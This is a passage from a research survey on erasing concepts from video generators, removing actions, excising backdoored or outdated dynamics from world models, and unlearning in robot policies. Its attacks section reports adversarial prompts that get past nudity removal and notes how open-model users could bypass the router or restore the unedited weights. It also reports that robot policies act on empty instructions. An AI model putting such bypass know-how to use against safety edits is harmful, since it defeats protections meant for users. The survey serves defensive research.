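
where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ and $T$ are a threshold and a width chosen for each concept. For "church", these are 0.336 and 0.020. A prompt with a similarity of 0.376 switches the church adapter on at 88% strength. At 0.276, the result is below the cutoff of 5% and the adapter stays off. Prompts that mention two removed objects can activate two adapters.

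One model with 16 concepts removed (the ten classes, five painters and nudity) had an average presence score of 4.9% for objects, ranging from 1.8% for cassette players to 7.5% for golf balls. A vision-language model gave an average of 4.8%, and human raters who didn't know which method had made each clip gave 5%. Removing ten classes instead of one raised the average score only from 3.1% to 4.9%. For prompts with two removed objects, the score was 4.0%, compared with 12.9% for VideoEraser. FVD rose by 7.8%.

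This result depends on adapters that FADE's router switches on at run time when it finds a match for the prompt. If it finds no match, only the closed-form weight edit is active, and the object can appear much as before.

### Concepts that return for a few frames

An average over frames can hide a short return. Suppose a clip has 21 frames. The classifier gives a score of 0.02 for the removed object in 20 of them and 0.90 in the other. The mean is

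$$\frac{20 \times 0.02 + 0.90}{21} \approx 0.06$$

The peak is 0.90, so a viewer may well notice the object even though the mean is low enough to look like a success. In an 81-frame clip with one frame at 0.90, the mean would be only 0.03, so the failure is harder to detect from the mean in longer clips. Li and colleagues call the difference between the peak and the mean the frame-reactivation gap, which is 0.84 here.

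They report it for four versions of FADE, in percentage points:

| Version | Presence score | Gap | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| Without the frame gate | 4.2% | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| Without the closed-form edit | 17.1% | 8.2 | 225.0 |
| One adapter for all concepts, no router | 1.8% | 0.9 | 729.1 |

Removing the frame gate slightly improves the mean but triples the gap between the mean and the peak. The average peak, which is the sum of the two columns, is 7.6% with the gate and 12.7% without it. The gate's benefit is moderate and depends on it receiving both inputs. When it received only the frame's position, the presence score was 7.5% and FVD rose to 220.3.

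The closed-form edit removes little by itself, but it is worth keeping because adapters trained without it (third row) leave more than three times as much of the objects and do more damage. The single adapter in the last row removes almost everything, but it leaves the model unable to make normal videos. It still has the best presence score and gap, so neither number is very useful without a measure of video quality.

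The gap is useful only alongside the mean or the peak, because an object that scores 0.98 in every frame gives a gap of zero. A single classifier error can also raise the peak. The evidence that older methods suffer more from brief returns is limited, because Li and colleagues show examples, such as a parachute that reappears after the refusal-vector edit, but report the gap only for FADE. The drift rate from EraseAnything++ measures part of the same problem. It would count an object that returns in the middle of a clip, but not one that appears at the start and then vanishes.

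### Other video models, styles and attacks

FADE also worked on models that read prompts through joint attention. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, the closed-form edit changes the matrices for text tokens. On CogVideoX, it has to change matrices that also process the video. These are the average presence scores for five object classes:

| Model | Unedited | VideoEraser | FADE | Increase in FVD with FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
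| Wan2.1-1.3B | 84.8% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 90.3% | 21.3% | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 81.5% | 18.3% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 72.6% | 15.3% | 9.2% | 17.2% |

The shared matrices in CogVideoX caused no obvious harm. The damage was greater on the two larger models. Li and colleagues kept the adapter settings chosen for the small model when they tested those two.

Styles are harder to judge than objects because they cover the whole frame and have no clear edge. *CleanVideo* (2026), another method that uses gates, describes its targets as concepts "with clear visual boundaries". VideoEraser's developers had GPT-4o pick the artist from a list. For removed artists, it picked the right one for 55% of AnimateDiff's clips, down from 93%. The developers acknowledge that their method removes styles only partly. In the Wan2.1 test, average similarity to the artist's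 works fell from 90.6% to 35.4% with FADE and to 74.6% with VideoEraser. Without a figure for how similar an ordinary clip would be, it is hard to tell how much of the style remains at 35.4%. On Wan2.2-5B, T2VUnlearning lowered the score for Van Gogh's style only from 0.239 to 0.214, while CLEAR lowered it to 0.107.

Li and colleagues tested attacks only on the removal of nudity. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that still succeeded on Wan2.1-1.3B.

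| Attack | Unedited | VideoEraser | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 93.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| P4D | 76.4% | 41.9% | 32.1% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 52.2% | 12.4% | 7.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 61.3% | 23.5% | 14.6% |

Between one in 14 and one in three prompts still worked, and none of these attacks targeted the router. An attacker who knows how the router works could look for a description of the concept whose tokens all stay below the threshold. An openly released model is easier to attack because FADE blends the original matrices with the edited ones at every step, so its files have to include both. Anyone who has the files can set $a$ to zero, switch off the adapters and get the unedited model back.

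## Removing actions from video

A single frame can show a parachute but often can't show whether someone is kicking. A raised leg could be part of a kick, a dance step or a stretch, and only the surrounding frames show which. Removing kicking therefore requires changing the movement across frames while keeping the person, the scene and all other movement. Freezing the clip would also remove the kick, so a method that ruins the video can still score well on a test that checks only for the action.

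*Human Motion Unlearning* (De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues, 2025) points out that a harmful action can consist entirely of harmless poses. A user can also request an action without naming it, for example by describing a man who pulls his arm back and then swings it forward. Actions are also harder to locate in the picture than objects. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) reports that Wan's attention to the word "cat" matched the area the cat occupied, while its attention to "kiss" gathered more loosely around the faces and lips.

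### Blanking the verb and collapsing time

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for a part of Wan2.1 where an edit could affect one action without affecting the others. They tested the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and the temporal position signal, which marks each frame's place in the clip.

The motion score comes from X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, and is higher when the action is present. The reported result is the drop in this score from the unedited model, so a positive number means a weaker action. The scale has no natural unit. On CogVideoX-2B, unedited clips of 20 actions scored between −0.71 and 3.55, with an average of 0.90.

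The first experiment set the verb's text encoding to zero in all 30 blocks of the model and kept the rest of the prompt. Five of six actions weakened, with an average drop of 0.70 across all six. Pushing weakened most (1.53), while punching did not weaken (−0.10). The text encoder may already have spread the meaning of "punch" to neighbouring words, as MACE reports for "puppy".

The second experiment changed the position signal. Wan2.1 rotates each query and key by an angle $\theta$ that depends on the frame's position, so attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are in time. Liu and Zhang multiplied the angle by a factor $\kappa$:

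$$e^{i\theta} \rightarrow e^{i\kappa\theta}$$

At $\kappa = 0$, every frame has the same position in time. The clips became almost static, losing camera and background movement along with the action. The researchers judged this only by eye.

An edit can therefore target a single action where the text enters the model, because each action has its own word there. Changing the position signal can't single out kicking, because all movement shares that signal. Blanking the verb shows where the request enters the model, but not where the model stores its knowledge of what a kick looks like.

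Individual attention heads, which compute attention separately within a layer, may also allow selective edits. According to *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026), some heads in video transformers specialise in links between frames and track movement more accurately than the others.

### ESD and UCE applied to actions

Liu and Zhang then ported ESD directly to Wan2.1. They used negative guidance to train the query, key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer for 1,000 steps. The training loss fell by about 97% for all six actions, but the actions weakened much less. The table shows the drop in motion score.

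| Intervention | Kick | Push | Bite | Punch | Slap | Headbutt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb blanked | 0.72 | 1.53 | 1.07 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| ESD | 0.18 | −0.05 | 1.64 | −0.67 | −0.30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Three of the six actions did not weaken after ESD. The average is positive only because of biting, and the mean of the other five is −0.05. Blanking the verb worked better on average, but the comparison favors this method because it deletes part of the user's request.

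In a larger test on 20 actions, ESD lowered the score by 0.33 on average and UCE by only 0.09. Both methods also did poorly at removing objects from the same model, Wan2.1, in FADE's test, so their weak results are probably due partly to the model rather than to the difficulty of removing actions.

UCE caused more damage in models that generate moving human skeletons. These models have no cross-attention for text, so De Matteis and colleagues edited the matrix that carries the text encoding into the motion model. On harmless movements, FID rose from 0.06 to 0.40 in MoMask and from 0.14 to 4.30 in BAMM. Some of the figures generated after editing stood still.

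The paper's own method, Latent Code Replacement, edits the codebook from which these models assemble movements. It finds entries that are common in violent movements but rare in others and overwrites them with a harmless entry plus a little noise. This left FID on harmless movements at 0.08 for MoMask and 0.14 for BAMM. The method removed little on Motion-X, a dataset with more violence, where MoMask's FID on violent movements rose only from 2.03 to 2.22, compared with 8.44 for a model trained without those movements.

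### How guidance enlarges what remains

To explain ESD's weak result, Liu and Zhang point to classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Let $\delta$ be the action's part of that difference, $\rho$ the share of it that the edit removes, and $s$ the guidance scale. The action then contributes

$$s\,(1-\rho)\,\delta$$

to the guided prediction. Suppose the edit removes 80% of the action's signal and the guidance scale is 5. The remaining 20% becomes $5 \times 0.2\,\delta = \delta$, which is the full strength of the original signal before guidance. This happens at every denoising step, so the contributions add up over the whole process.

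However, guidance also multiplies the signal in the unedited model, where the action contributes $5\delta$, so the remainder is still only a fifth of the usual signal. Guidance can explain a visible kick only if that fifth is enough to produce one. Stable Diffusion also uses guidance, and ESD removes many objects from it, so guidance alone can't explain why actions survive.

With ESD's common setting of $\eta = 1$, the target is $-\delta$, so training starts $2\delta$ away from it. If the loss is a squared error, the 97% fall in the loss leaves about 17% of that distance, or $0.35\delta$. On its training inputs, the edited model should therefore have moved past zero and started to steer away from the action. The surviving signal probably comes from inputs unlike those used in training, such as other prompts or clips at a different stage of denoising.

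Liu and Zhang call their account "one possible reading" and note that the loss does not directly determine how much of the signal remains. They also describe their ESD experiment as one configuration, not an upper limit on what weight edits can achieve.

### MUTE: subtracting the action at every step

Their own method, MUTE, is a run-time correction that removes the action's contribution before guidance can multiply it. It works as follows:

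1. The program looks for the action's keyword, such as "kicks", in the prompt. After text encoding, it replaces the keyword's vectors with the average vector of the whole encoded prompt. If it finds no keyword, it generates the video as usual.
2. At each denoising step, the model predicts the velocity twice for the same unfinished clip, with the original encoding $c$ and with the neutralised one $\tilde c$. The difference estimates what the verb contributes:

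$$d_t = v(x_t, t, c) - v(x_t, t, \tilde c)$$

3. The program measures the size of $d_t$ at every position in the clip and divides by the largest value. This gives a mask $M_t$ that is 1 where the verb has the most effect and close to 0 in most of the background.
4. It subtracts the masked difference from the prediction with the prompt, where $\alpha$ is the strength:

$$v_{\text{erased}} = v(x_t, t, c) - \alpha\, M_t \odot d_t$$

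5. The model makes its usual prediction without a prompt, and guidance combines this with $v_{\text{erased}}$.

The experiments used $\alpha = 5$. Liu and Zhang chose a value above 1 because other words in the prompt can carry part of the action's meaning. Where the mask is 1, MUTE subtracts five times the verb's estimated contribution, which pushes that contribution well past zero, much as ESD's target does. Where the mask is 0.2, MUTE subtracts exactly the estimated contribution, and where the mask is 0.05, it subtracts only a quarter of it.

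MUTE needs three predictions per step instead of two, which makes generation about 47% slower. Liu and Zhang also used MUTE to remove an action and an object together, such as kicking and a door, by adding a fourth prediction.

### Results on 20 actions

The table gives the average drop in motion score on Wan2.1-1.3B, with up to three prompts per action. The last column shows the number of actions whose score fell.

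| Method | Where it acts | Average drop | Actions weakened, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Weights | 0.09 | 13 |
| Negative prompting | Run time | 0.24 | 14 |
| ESD | Weights | 0.33 | 11 |
| T2VUnlearning | Added adapters | 0.50 | 15 |
| VideoEraser | Run time | 1.09 | 19 |
| MUTE | Run time | 1.24 | 19 |

MUTE beat VideoEraser on 14 actions but failed on choking, where the motion score rose by 0.40. With so few prompts, one result can change the average considerably. Liu and Zhang report a drop of 3.81 for punching in this test but −0.08 in their earlier comparison on six actions. With the earlier figure, MUTE's average would be 1.04, slightly below VideoEraser's.

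The human study supports MUTE more clearly. For one prompt per action, seventeen volunteers watched the original clip beside the two edited ones, without knowing which method had made each. They preferred MUTE for suppressing the action in 57.9% of judgments and VideoEraser in 12.1%, and saw no clear difference in the rest. For visual quality, they preferred MUTE in 82.4% and VideoEraser in 7.6%. In some of VideoEraser's clips, the kicking person's shoe disappeared or a stray hand appeared on a box. VideoEraser's motion score may also overstate its success, because many of its clips barely move, as Fan and colleagues found on Open-Sora.

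MUTE often changes much more than the action. On Wan2.1, its clips had an average perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.69 from the originals and a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.31, where identical clips would score 0 and 1. Liu and Zhang's examples do keep the same person and door, with the person standing calmly in front of it. Liu and Zhang give no such figures for the other methods, so it is unclear whether MUTE preserves scenes better than those methods do.

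An ablation on five of the actions helps to show where the effect comes from:

| Version | Drop in motion score | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTE | 1.84 | 0.697 | 0.308 |
| Without the mask | 1.97 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Random direction of equal size | 1.19 | 0.503 | 0.508 |
| $\alpha = 1$, without the mask | 1.53 | 0.647 | 0.351 |

A random disturbance lowers the motion score almost two-thirds as much as MUTE does, so the score partly reflects general disruption of the clip. The mask makes no measurable difference to how well the scene is preserved, but Liu and Zhang keep it because they saw background artefacts without it.

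The last row is equivalent to generating the video from the neutralised prompt, because subtracting $d_t$ once leaves the prediction for that prompt. This needs no third prediction and achieves 83% of MUTE's drop, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the verb out of the prompt.

MUTE was weaker on CogVideoX-2B. The average motion score fell from 0.90 to 0.61, and six of the 20 actions did not weaken. The score for shooting rose from 2.03 to 3.00. The model's joint attention may spread the verb's effect across more of the clip. The scene changed less than on Wan2.1, with an LPIPS of 0.45.

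A more basic limit is that MUTE needs a keyword. If a prompt describes a punch as an arm swinging forward, MUTE does nothing unless someone first identifies the words that convey the action. Like VideoEraser, it is also a run-time correction that users of an open model can switch off.

### FOMO: training towards a different action

A trained edit can remove actions more successfully than the ESD port did. *FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained low-rank adapters on HunyuanVideo to replace each action with a harmless one, so that, for example, running became walking and fighting became a calm conversation.

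The frozen original model processes the same unfinished clip twice, once with the prompt "a person running" and once with "a person walking". Training moves the edited model's attention outputs for the running prompt towards the original model's outputs for the walking prompt. It does this only in regions linked to the action and only in the attention heads whose outputs vary most between frames. Another loss keeps the rest of the scene close to the original.

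A vision-language model judged how often the action still appeared:

| Removed action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 100% | 20% |
| Jumping | 85% | 0% |
| Dancing | 100% | 10% |
| Fighting | 95% | 0% |
| Brandishing a knife | 100% | 45% |
| Sticking out the tongue | 100% | 0% |

The average fell from 96.7% to 12.5%, and LPIPS was 0.35. This suggests that ESD's poor result on Wan2.1 doesn't reflect a general limit of weight edits. But Rudnik and colleagues tested no other method on actions, and their model, prompts and measure of success differ from Liu and Zhang's, so the results don't show whether FOMO is better than MUTE. Rudnik and colleagues also used only prompts that describe the action explicitly, so they didn't test indirect requests.

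FOMO also reduced the share of clips with substantial motion from 73% to 40%. Some of this drop was intended, because standing still was the replacement for jumping and dancing.

Edits meant to remove other concepts can also remove actions. When Rudnik and colleagues used a port of ESD to remove nudity from HunyuanVideo, the model's score for ordinary human actions fell from 90 to 46. FOMO's nudity edit lowered it only to 85.

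Sometimes the rest of the scene has to change for the edited video to make sense. In one of the paper's examples, the original video shows a crowd and police officers around a dead body. The edit removes the body, and the people no longer look at where it lay. A frame-by-frame comparison with the original counts this change in behaviour as damage, even though the video would look stranger if the crowd still stared at an empty patch of street.

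## Removing learned dynamics from world models

A world model predicts what happens next after an action. Given a robot's current state and a command to push off with one leg, it estimates where the body will be a moment later. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) defines an environment's dynamics as the rule that links a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ to the next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

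A planner can use a world model to compare actions before a robot takes any of them. If the model learned from recordings made when the robot was carrying a heavy load, its predictions will be wrong once the load is gone. Removing those dynamics means changing the weights so that the model predicts movement without the load and its other predictions stay accurate. Many world models take no text prompt, so the developer has to specify what to remove by listing the recorded steps that contain it.

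### Compact models and interactive video

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts world models into five overlapping families. The clearest contrast is between latent state-space models and interactive video simulators. A latent state-space model compresses each observation into a short vector and predicts the next vector. The Dreamer models work this way, and an agent can train its policy, the rule that chooses its actions, on sequences the model predicts. An interactive video simulator predicts the frames themselves. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes two examples: Genie, which learned from unlabelled internet video to generate playable 2D platform games, and Oasis, which generates a first-person Minecraft world in real time.

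As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have removed anything from the weights of an interactive video simulator. Developers have mostly relied on guardrails to block harmful video, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that these are far less developed than those for language models. *World Editing* (2026) concerns worlds written as program code, which an agent can rewrite without changing a neural network.

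Some of the video methods might carry over, because many recent video world models are diffusion models, according to *StressDream* (2026), and so make the kind of prediction that ESD trains on. But world models also respond to earlier frames and to actions, and either could introduce a removed object without anyone naming it. The object could also persist, because some generators store past frames as keys and values in a cache and read them when producing later frames (*Memory Forcing*, 2026).

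### Removing part of a policy

Earlier work on unlearning in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, changed the agent's policy, not a simulator. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) makes an agent unlearn a whole environment, and *Data Duplication* (2025) defines the goal of such unlearning as a policy that collects as little reward as possible in that environment. *TrajDeleter* (2024) makes agents forget particular recorded trajectories.

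An agent's policy and world model can forget separately. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), DreamerV3 agents learned several tasks in sequence while continuing to train on stored data from earlier ones. The policy lost an early task, but the world model's reward predictions still separated success from failure about as well as before, with the difference at 99%, 106% and 101% of its original size in three runs. An agent's failure at a task therefore doesn't show that its world model has lost the dynamics. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on imagined sequences can keep the world model's biases even when it no longer uses the model, so editing the model doesn't automatically repair the policy.

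Further training can make a world model forget, but not selectively. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on successive tasks without protection against forgetting was accurate only in the part of the environment used for the latest task. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) uses forgetting to adapt when physics changes. Its agent monitors its prediction error, discards old data when it detects a change, and refits the model. This suits a robot that can gather new experience, but gives the developer little control over what else the model forgets.

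### How a small error grows

To look 50 steps ahead, a world model feeds each prediction into the next one. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the edited model's state and the correct one, $\epsilon$ the largest new error in a single step, and $L$ the factor by which a step can enlarge an existing error. He and Zhang (2026), in *ADE*, use the bound

$$d_{t+1} \leq L\,d_t + \epsilon$$

Suppose the edit adds an error of 0.01 at every step. If errors only add up ($L = 1$), the bound after 50 steps is 0.5. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 5% ($L = 1.05$), it is

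$$0.01 \times \frac{1.05^{50} - 1}{0.05} \approx 2.1$$

If a model shrinks errors by 5% per step, its error would stay below 0.2 however long the rollout. Models with the same one-step accuracy can therefore make very different long-range predictions. Autoregressive image generators drift in a similar way, but a planner acts on a world model's predictions, and an early error might make a blocked path look clear.

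Dreamer also keeps a memory. With $z_t$ for the compressed observation and $h_t$ for the recurrent state, the update is

$$h_{t+1} = \text{GRU}\big(h_t,\; \psi(W[z_t; a_t] + b)\big)$$

where $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the GRU is a small network that mixes the old state with the new input. If a false reading enters at step 10, every later state can contain a trace of it. Deleting step 10 from the training data leaves those traces in the steps that follow.

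A one-step test can miss effects that appear in later steps. He and Zhang disturbed the internal state of a world model for a simulated one-legged robot along different directions. The disturbances were equal in size and had the same effect on the next prediction. Over steps 6 to 30, however, disturbances along the directions chosen for strong propagation produced 5.8 times as much divergence as the others.

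The choice of replacement matters too. An image generator can leave an empty wall where an object was, but a world model that outputs zero velocity for a running robot wrongly predicts that the robot will stand still. Methods that push the unwanted response towards zero can therefore replace one false prediction with another.

### Analytical Dynamics Excision

Analytical Dynamics Excision (ADE), which He and Zhang published in December 2026, is a closed-form edit for latent world models. It changes about a third of the weights without training. The forget set contains the unwanted steps and all later steps in the same episode, because the recurrent state may carry the unwanted steps' influence to the end.

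For each layer that ADE may edit, the developer stores the number of inputs $u$, their sum and the sum of their products $uu^\top$ over all the training data. The program computes the same quantities for the forget set and subtracts them from the stored ones, which leaves the totals for the retained data. For example, if five values sum to 15 and the one to forget is 11, the other four sum to 4 and have a mean of 1. The program can calculate this without the four individual values. It uses the sums of products in the same way to find the spread of the retained data.

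ADE can therefore work after the developer has deleted the retained recordings, as long as someone saved the sums beforehand and the forget data is still available.

**Removing unused directions.** From these sums, the program finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the retained inputs. It then removes the layer's response to the forget data in the remaining directions. If $\Delta W$ is the part it subtracts and $\bar u$ the mean retained input, the new weights and offset are

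$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \Delta W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b + \Delta W\,\bar u$$

Because $\Delta W$ is zero along the retained directions, this is a null-space edit, like AlphaEdit for language models. The change to $b$ prevents the response from collapsing to zero.

Suppose a layer predicts a robot's velocity as $2u_1 - u_2$, and $u_2$ is always 1 in the retained data. The input $(u_1, u_2) = (3, 1)$ gives a velocity of 5. A planted trigger raises $u_2$ to 7, so the prediction becomes −1 and the robot appears to move backwards. ADE removes the response to $u_2$ and changes the offset from 0 to −1. The layer then ignores the trigger but still responds to $u_1$, so (3, 7) gives 5 and (4, 7) gives 7, as (3, 1) and (4, 1) did before the edit.

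**Correcting the recurrent weights.** Unwanted dynamics may also use directions that the retained data need. Here ADE weakens the response instead of deleting it. Let $c_r$ be the retained data's variance along one direction and $c_e$ the forget data's excess variance above a threshold. Apart from a small stabilising term, ADE multiplies the response by

$$1 - \frac{c_e}{2c_r + c_e}$$

With $c_r = 1$ and $c_e = 8$, only 20% of the response remains. ADE applies this correction to the input layer and part of the layer that reads observations, then to the recurrent weights, which carry $h_t$ forward. It weakens at most three directions in the recurrent weights to limit damage to ordinary memory.

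**Refitting the output layers.** The last stage recalculates the layers that predict the reward and the next compressed state. If $\Theta_0$ is an old output layer and $\Theta_{\text{nom}}$ a layer fitted to the retained data alone, the new layer $\Theta$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|\Theta u - \Theta_0 u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|\Theta u - \Theta_{\text{nom}} u\|^2$$

plus a small penalty on the size of the change. This resembles UCE's objective, with the predictions of $\Theta_{\text{nom}}$ as the anchor. It compares averages, not totals, so a million retained steps don't drown out a few thousand forgotten ones.

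The order of the edits matters because each one changes the inputs to later layers. The program therefore reruns the forget sequences through the partly edited model before each stage. In a test on the one-legged robot, using these updated inputs for the final refit lowered the prediction error for 73% of starting points with outdated histories and 80% of those with normal histories.

### Removing planted velocity flips and rewards

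He and Zhang tested ADE on DreamerV1 models of three simulated robots: HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have two legs, and Hopper, which has one. Each model learned from a million ordinary steps plus a set of altered ones. In the first experiment, an unusual sensor reading followed by a particular action reversed the robot's velocity. In the second, the unusual reading added 100 to the reward. A planted association like this, between a trigger and a false outcome, is called a backdoor.

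The paper compares ADE with seven other methods and with a model retrained without the altered data. The simplest of the seven, plain fine-tuning, used five passes over the million ordinary steps. The table shows results for the velocity backdoor, averaged over three training runs. One-step distance measures how far a model's predictions are from the retrained model's. The 50-step error is for rollouts that start from forget-set states. The planning score measures how well the model ranks possible action sequences, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

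| Robot | Version | Flipped velocities | One-step distance | 50-step error | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Unedited | 100% | 6.17 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| | ADE | 0% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| | Retrained | 0% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Walker2d | Unedited | 91% | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| | Fine-tuning | 7% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| | ADE | 8% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
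| | Retrained | 8% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | Unedited | 100% | 3.86 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| | ADE | 0% | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| | Retrained | 0% | 0 | 2.26 | 0.67 |

ADE and fine-tuning removed the flips equally well. ADE led to better planning, especially on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and doesn't need the retained recordings. Fine-tuning had the lower 50-step error on HalfCheetah and came closer to the retrained model's one-step predictions on Walker2d and Hopper.

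In long rollouts on Hopper, the retrained model has a much larger error than the model with the backdoor, probably because it never saw anything like the trigger states. A low error in rollouts from those states therefore doesn't by itself show that the backdoor is gone.

ADE also removed the false rewards. The average excess fell from 94.9 to −0.25 on HalfCheetah, from 97.2 to −0.08 on Walker2d and from 97.1 to −0.01 on Hopper. Fine-tuning did about as well on HalfCheetah and Hopper but left an excess of 9.9 on Walker2d. Fine-tuning again had the lower 50-step error on HalfCheetah, 0.16 compared with ADE's 0.23.

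Gradient ascent and gradient difference left both backdoors largely intact. He and Zhang explain that only very small updates kept the rollouts stable, and these were too weak to remove anything. NPO removed the velocity flips on Hopper but raised the 50-step error from 0.40 to 3.19.

A simpler null-space edit, which projects each layer separately and doesn't rerun the sequences, was a stronger competitor to ADE. For the velocity backdoor, the researchers trained policies inside each Walker2d model, starting from forget-set states, and tested them in the physics simulator. The policies scored 13 with the unedited model, 30 after fine-tuning, 59 after ADE and 62 after the simpler edit. But for the reward backdoor, the simpler edit scored 10, compared with 53 for ADE.

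Each competing method ran with eight to ten settings per task, and the comparison used the setting with the smallest one-step distance from the retrained model. That selection rule may have reduced the competing methods' accuracy in planning and long rollouts. ADE used one fixed configuration throughout.

On a laptop graphics processor, ADE took an average of 4.0 seconds and fine-tuning took 17.8, so the paper reports that ADE is 4.4 times faster. On the backdoor tasks alone, ADE took about one second. The simpler null-space edit was faster than ADE, averaging 0.4 seconds.

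### Removing outdated friction and mass

Data from a robot with a heavier body stands out less from normal data than a backdoor trigger does, because the robot still moves through many of the same positions. He and Zhang added 100,000 steps to the training data, recorded with either a tenth of the normal friction or twice the normal mass and inertia, then tried to remove what the models had learned from them.

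Their main measure compares the prediction error under the changed physics, $E_{\text{changed}}$, with the error under normal physics, $E_{\text{normal}}$, while a planner controls the robot:

$$\frac{E_{\text{changed}} - E_{\text{normal}}}{E_{\text{changed}} + E_{\text{normal}}}$$

The score is an average over episodes. A score of zero means the model predicts equally well under the unchanged and changed physics. If the error is three times as large under the changed physics, the score is 0.5. A good edit should bring the score close to the retrained model's.

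| Change | Robot | Unedited | Fine-tuning | NPO | ADE | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | HalfCheetah | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | Walker2d | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| | Hopper | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Mass | HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Walker2d | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Hopper | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

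ADE beat fine-tuning in every row. It nearly matched retraining for HalfCheetah's mass, but on Hopper it closed only a little over half the gap. NPO scored higher than ADE for friction on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but its 50-step error on Hopper was 0.81, compared with 0.12 for ADE.

Removing doubled mass with ADE made one-step predictions less like those of a clean, retrained model. The distance between them rose from 0.052 to 0.080 on Walker2d and from 0.022 to 0.029 on Hopper, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.035 and 0.014. ADE still improved long rollouts. On Walker2d, its 50-step error fell from 1.50 to 0.80, compared with 1.06 for fine-tuning.

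The simpler null-space edit worked poorly because the outdated and ordinary movements use the same directions. For friction on HalfCheetah and mass on Walker2d, the best setting found in its search left the weights unchanged.

A separate experiment on Hopper tested whether ADE repairs the recurrent state. The model received 15 steps of observations with doubled mass, then one observation from the robot with normal mass, and predicted the next 30 steps. ADE reduced the error over steps 6 to 30 by 32%, to about the level of the retrained model. It also reduced the predictions' pull towards the heavy robot's path by 66%. A control with an equally large jump in the observation but no change in mass showed no significant reduction.

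Leaving out the parts of ADE one at a time on Hopper confirms that they have different effects. Without the removal of unused directions, all the velocity flips returned. Without the output refit, the 50-step error rose by 63% to 80%. Without the recurrent correction, the backdoors still disappeared, but the score for changed mass fell from 0.33 to 0.01.

### Transfer to DreamerV3 and the limits of the method

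DreamerV3 represents each observation as a set of categories instead of continuous numbers and divides its recurrent state into blocks. He and Zhang applied ADE to DreamerV3 with the same settings, but only on Hopper and with one training run. Velocity flips again fell from 100% to 0%, and the excess reward fell from 97.1 to about zero.

Changed physics was harder to remove. The friction score rose from 0.17 to 0.28, about half the retrained model's 0.55. The mass score rose from −0.17 to 0, compared with 0.46 after retraining, and the 50-step error did not improve. The backdoor result transfers well in this small test, but the correction for outdated mass may depend on DreamerV1's simpler recurrent state.

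All these models take numerical readings such as joint angles and velocities, not images. A model that learns from pixels first passes each image through a deep nonlinear encoder, which ADE leaves unchanged. The encoder could mix a visual trigger with ordinary features before the signal reaches the layers that ADE can edit. He and Zhang leave pixel-based and transformer world models to future work, so ADE doesn't yet offer a way to remove an object or event from a simulator like Genie or Oasis.

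## Removing behaviour from robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy that predicts the robot's next movement from a camera image and a written instruction. OpenVLA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. It has the same three parts as LLaVA (a vision encoder, a projector and a language model), but its language model outputs actions instead of words. Each action has seven numbers, six for moving the arm and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides each number's range into bins and gives every bin a token. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the model predicts again.

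Because of this loop, a test of removal has to let the robot act, which researchers call a closed-loop test. A robot that predicts a wrong token on a recorded frame may still reach the cup by a slightly different path. But a small error can also move the arm into an unfamiliar position, where the next prediction is worse. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two edits to one policy in simulation. One edit ruined both skills tested, while the other left one skill working in 90% of trials. Yet the edit that ruined both skills raised the prediction error on recorded actions less than the other did.

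### Where a bad action comes from

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to pick up a blue cup but grasps a red one. The vision encoder may misread the colour, the model may link the words "blue cup" to the wrong object, or the robot may tend to reach for a certain cup whatever the instruction.

Such habits can be strong. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

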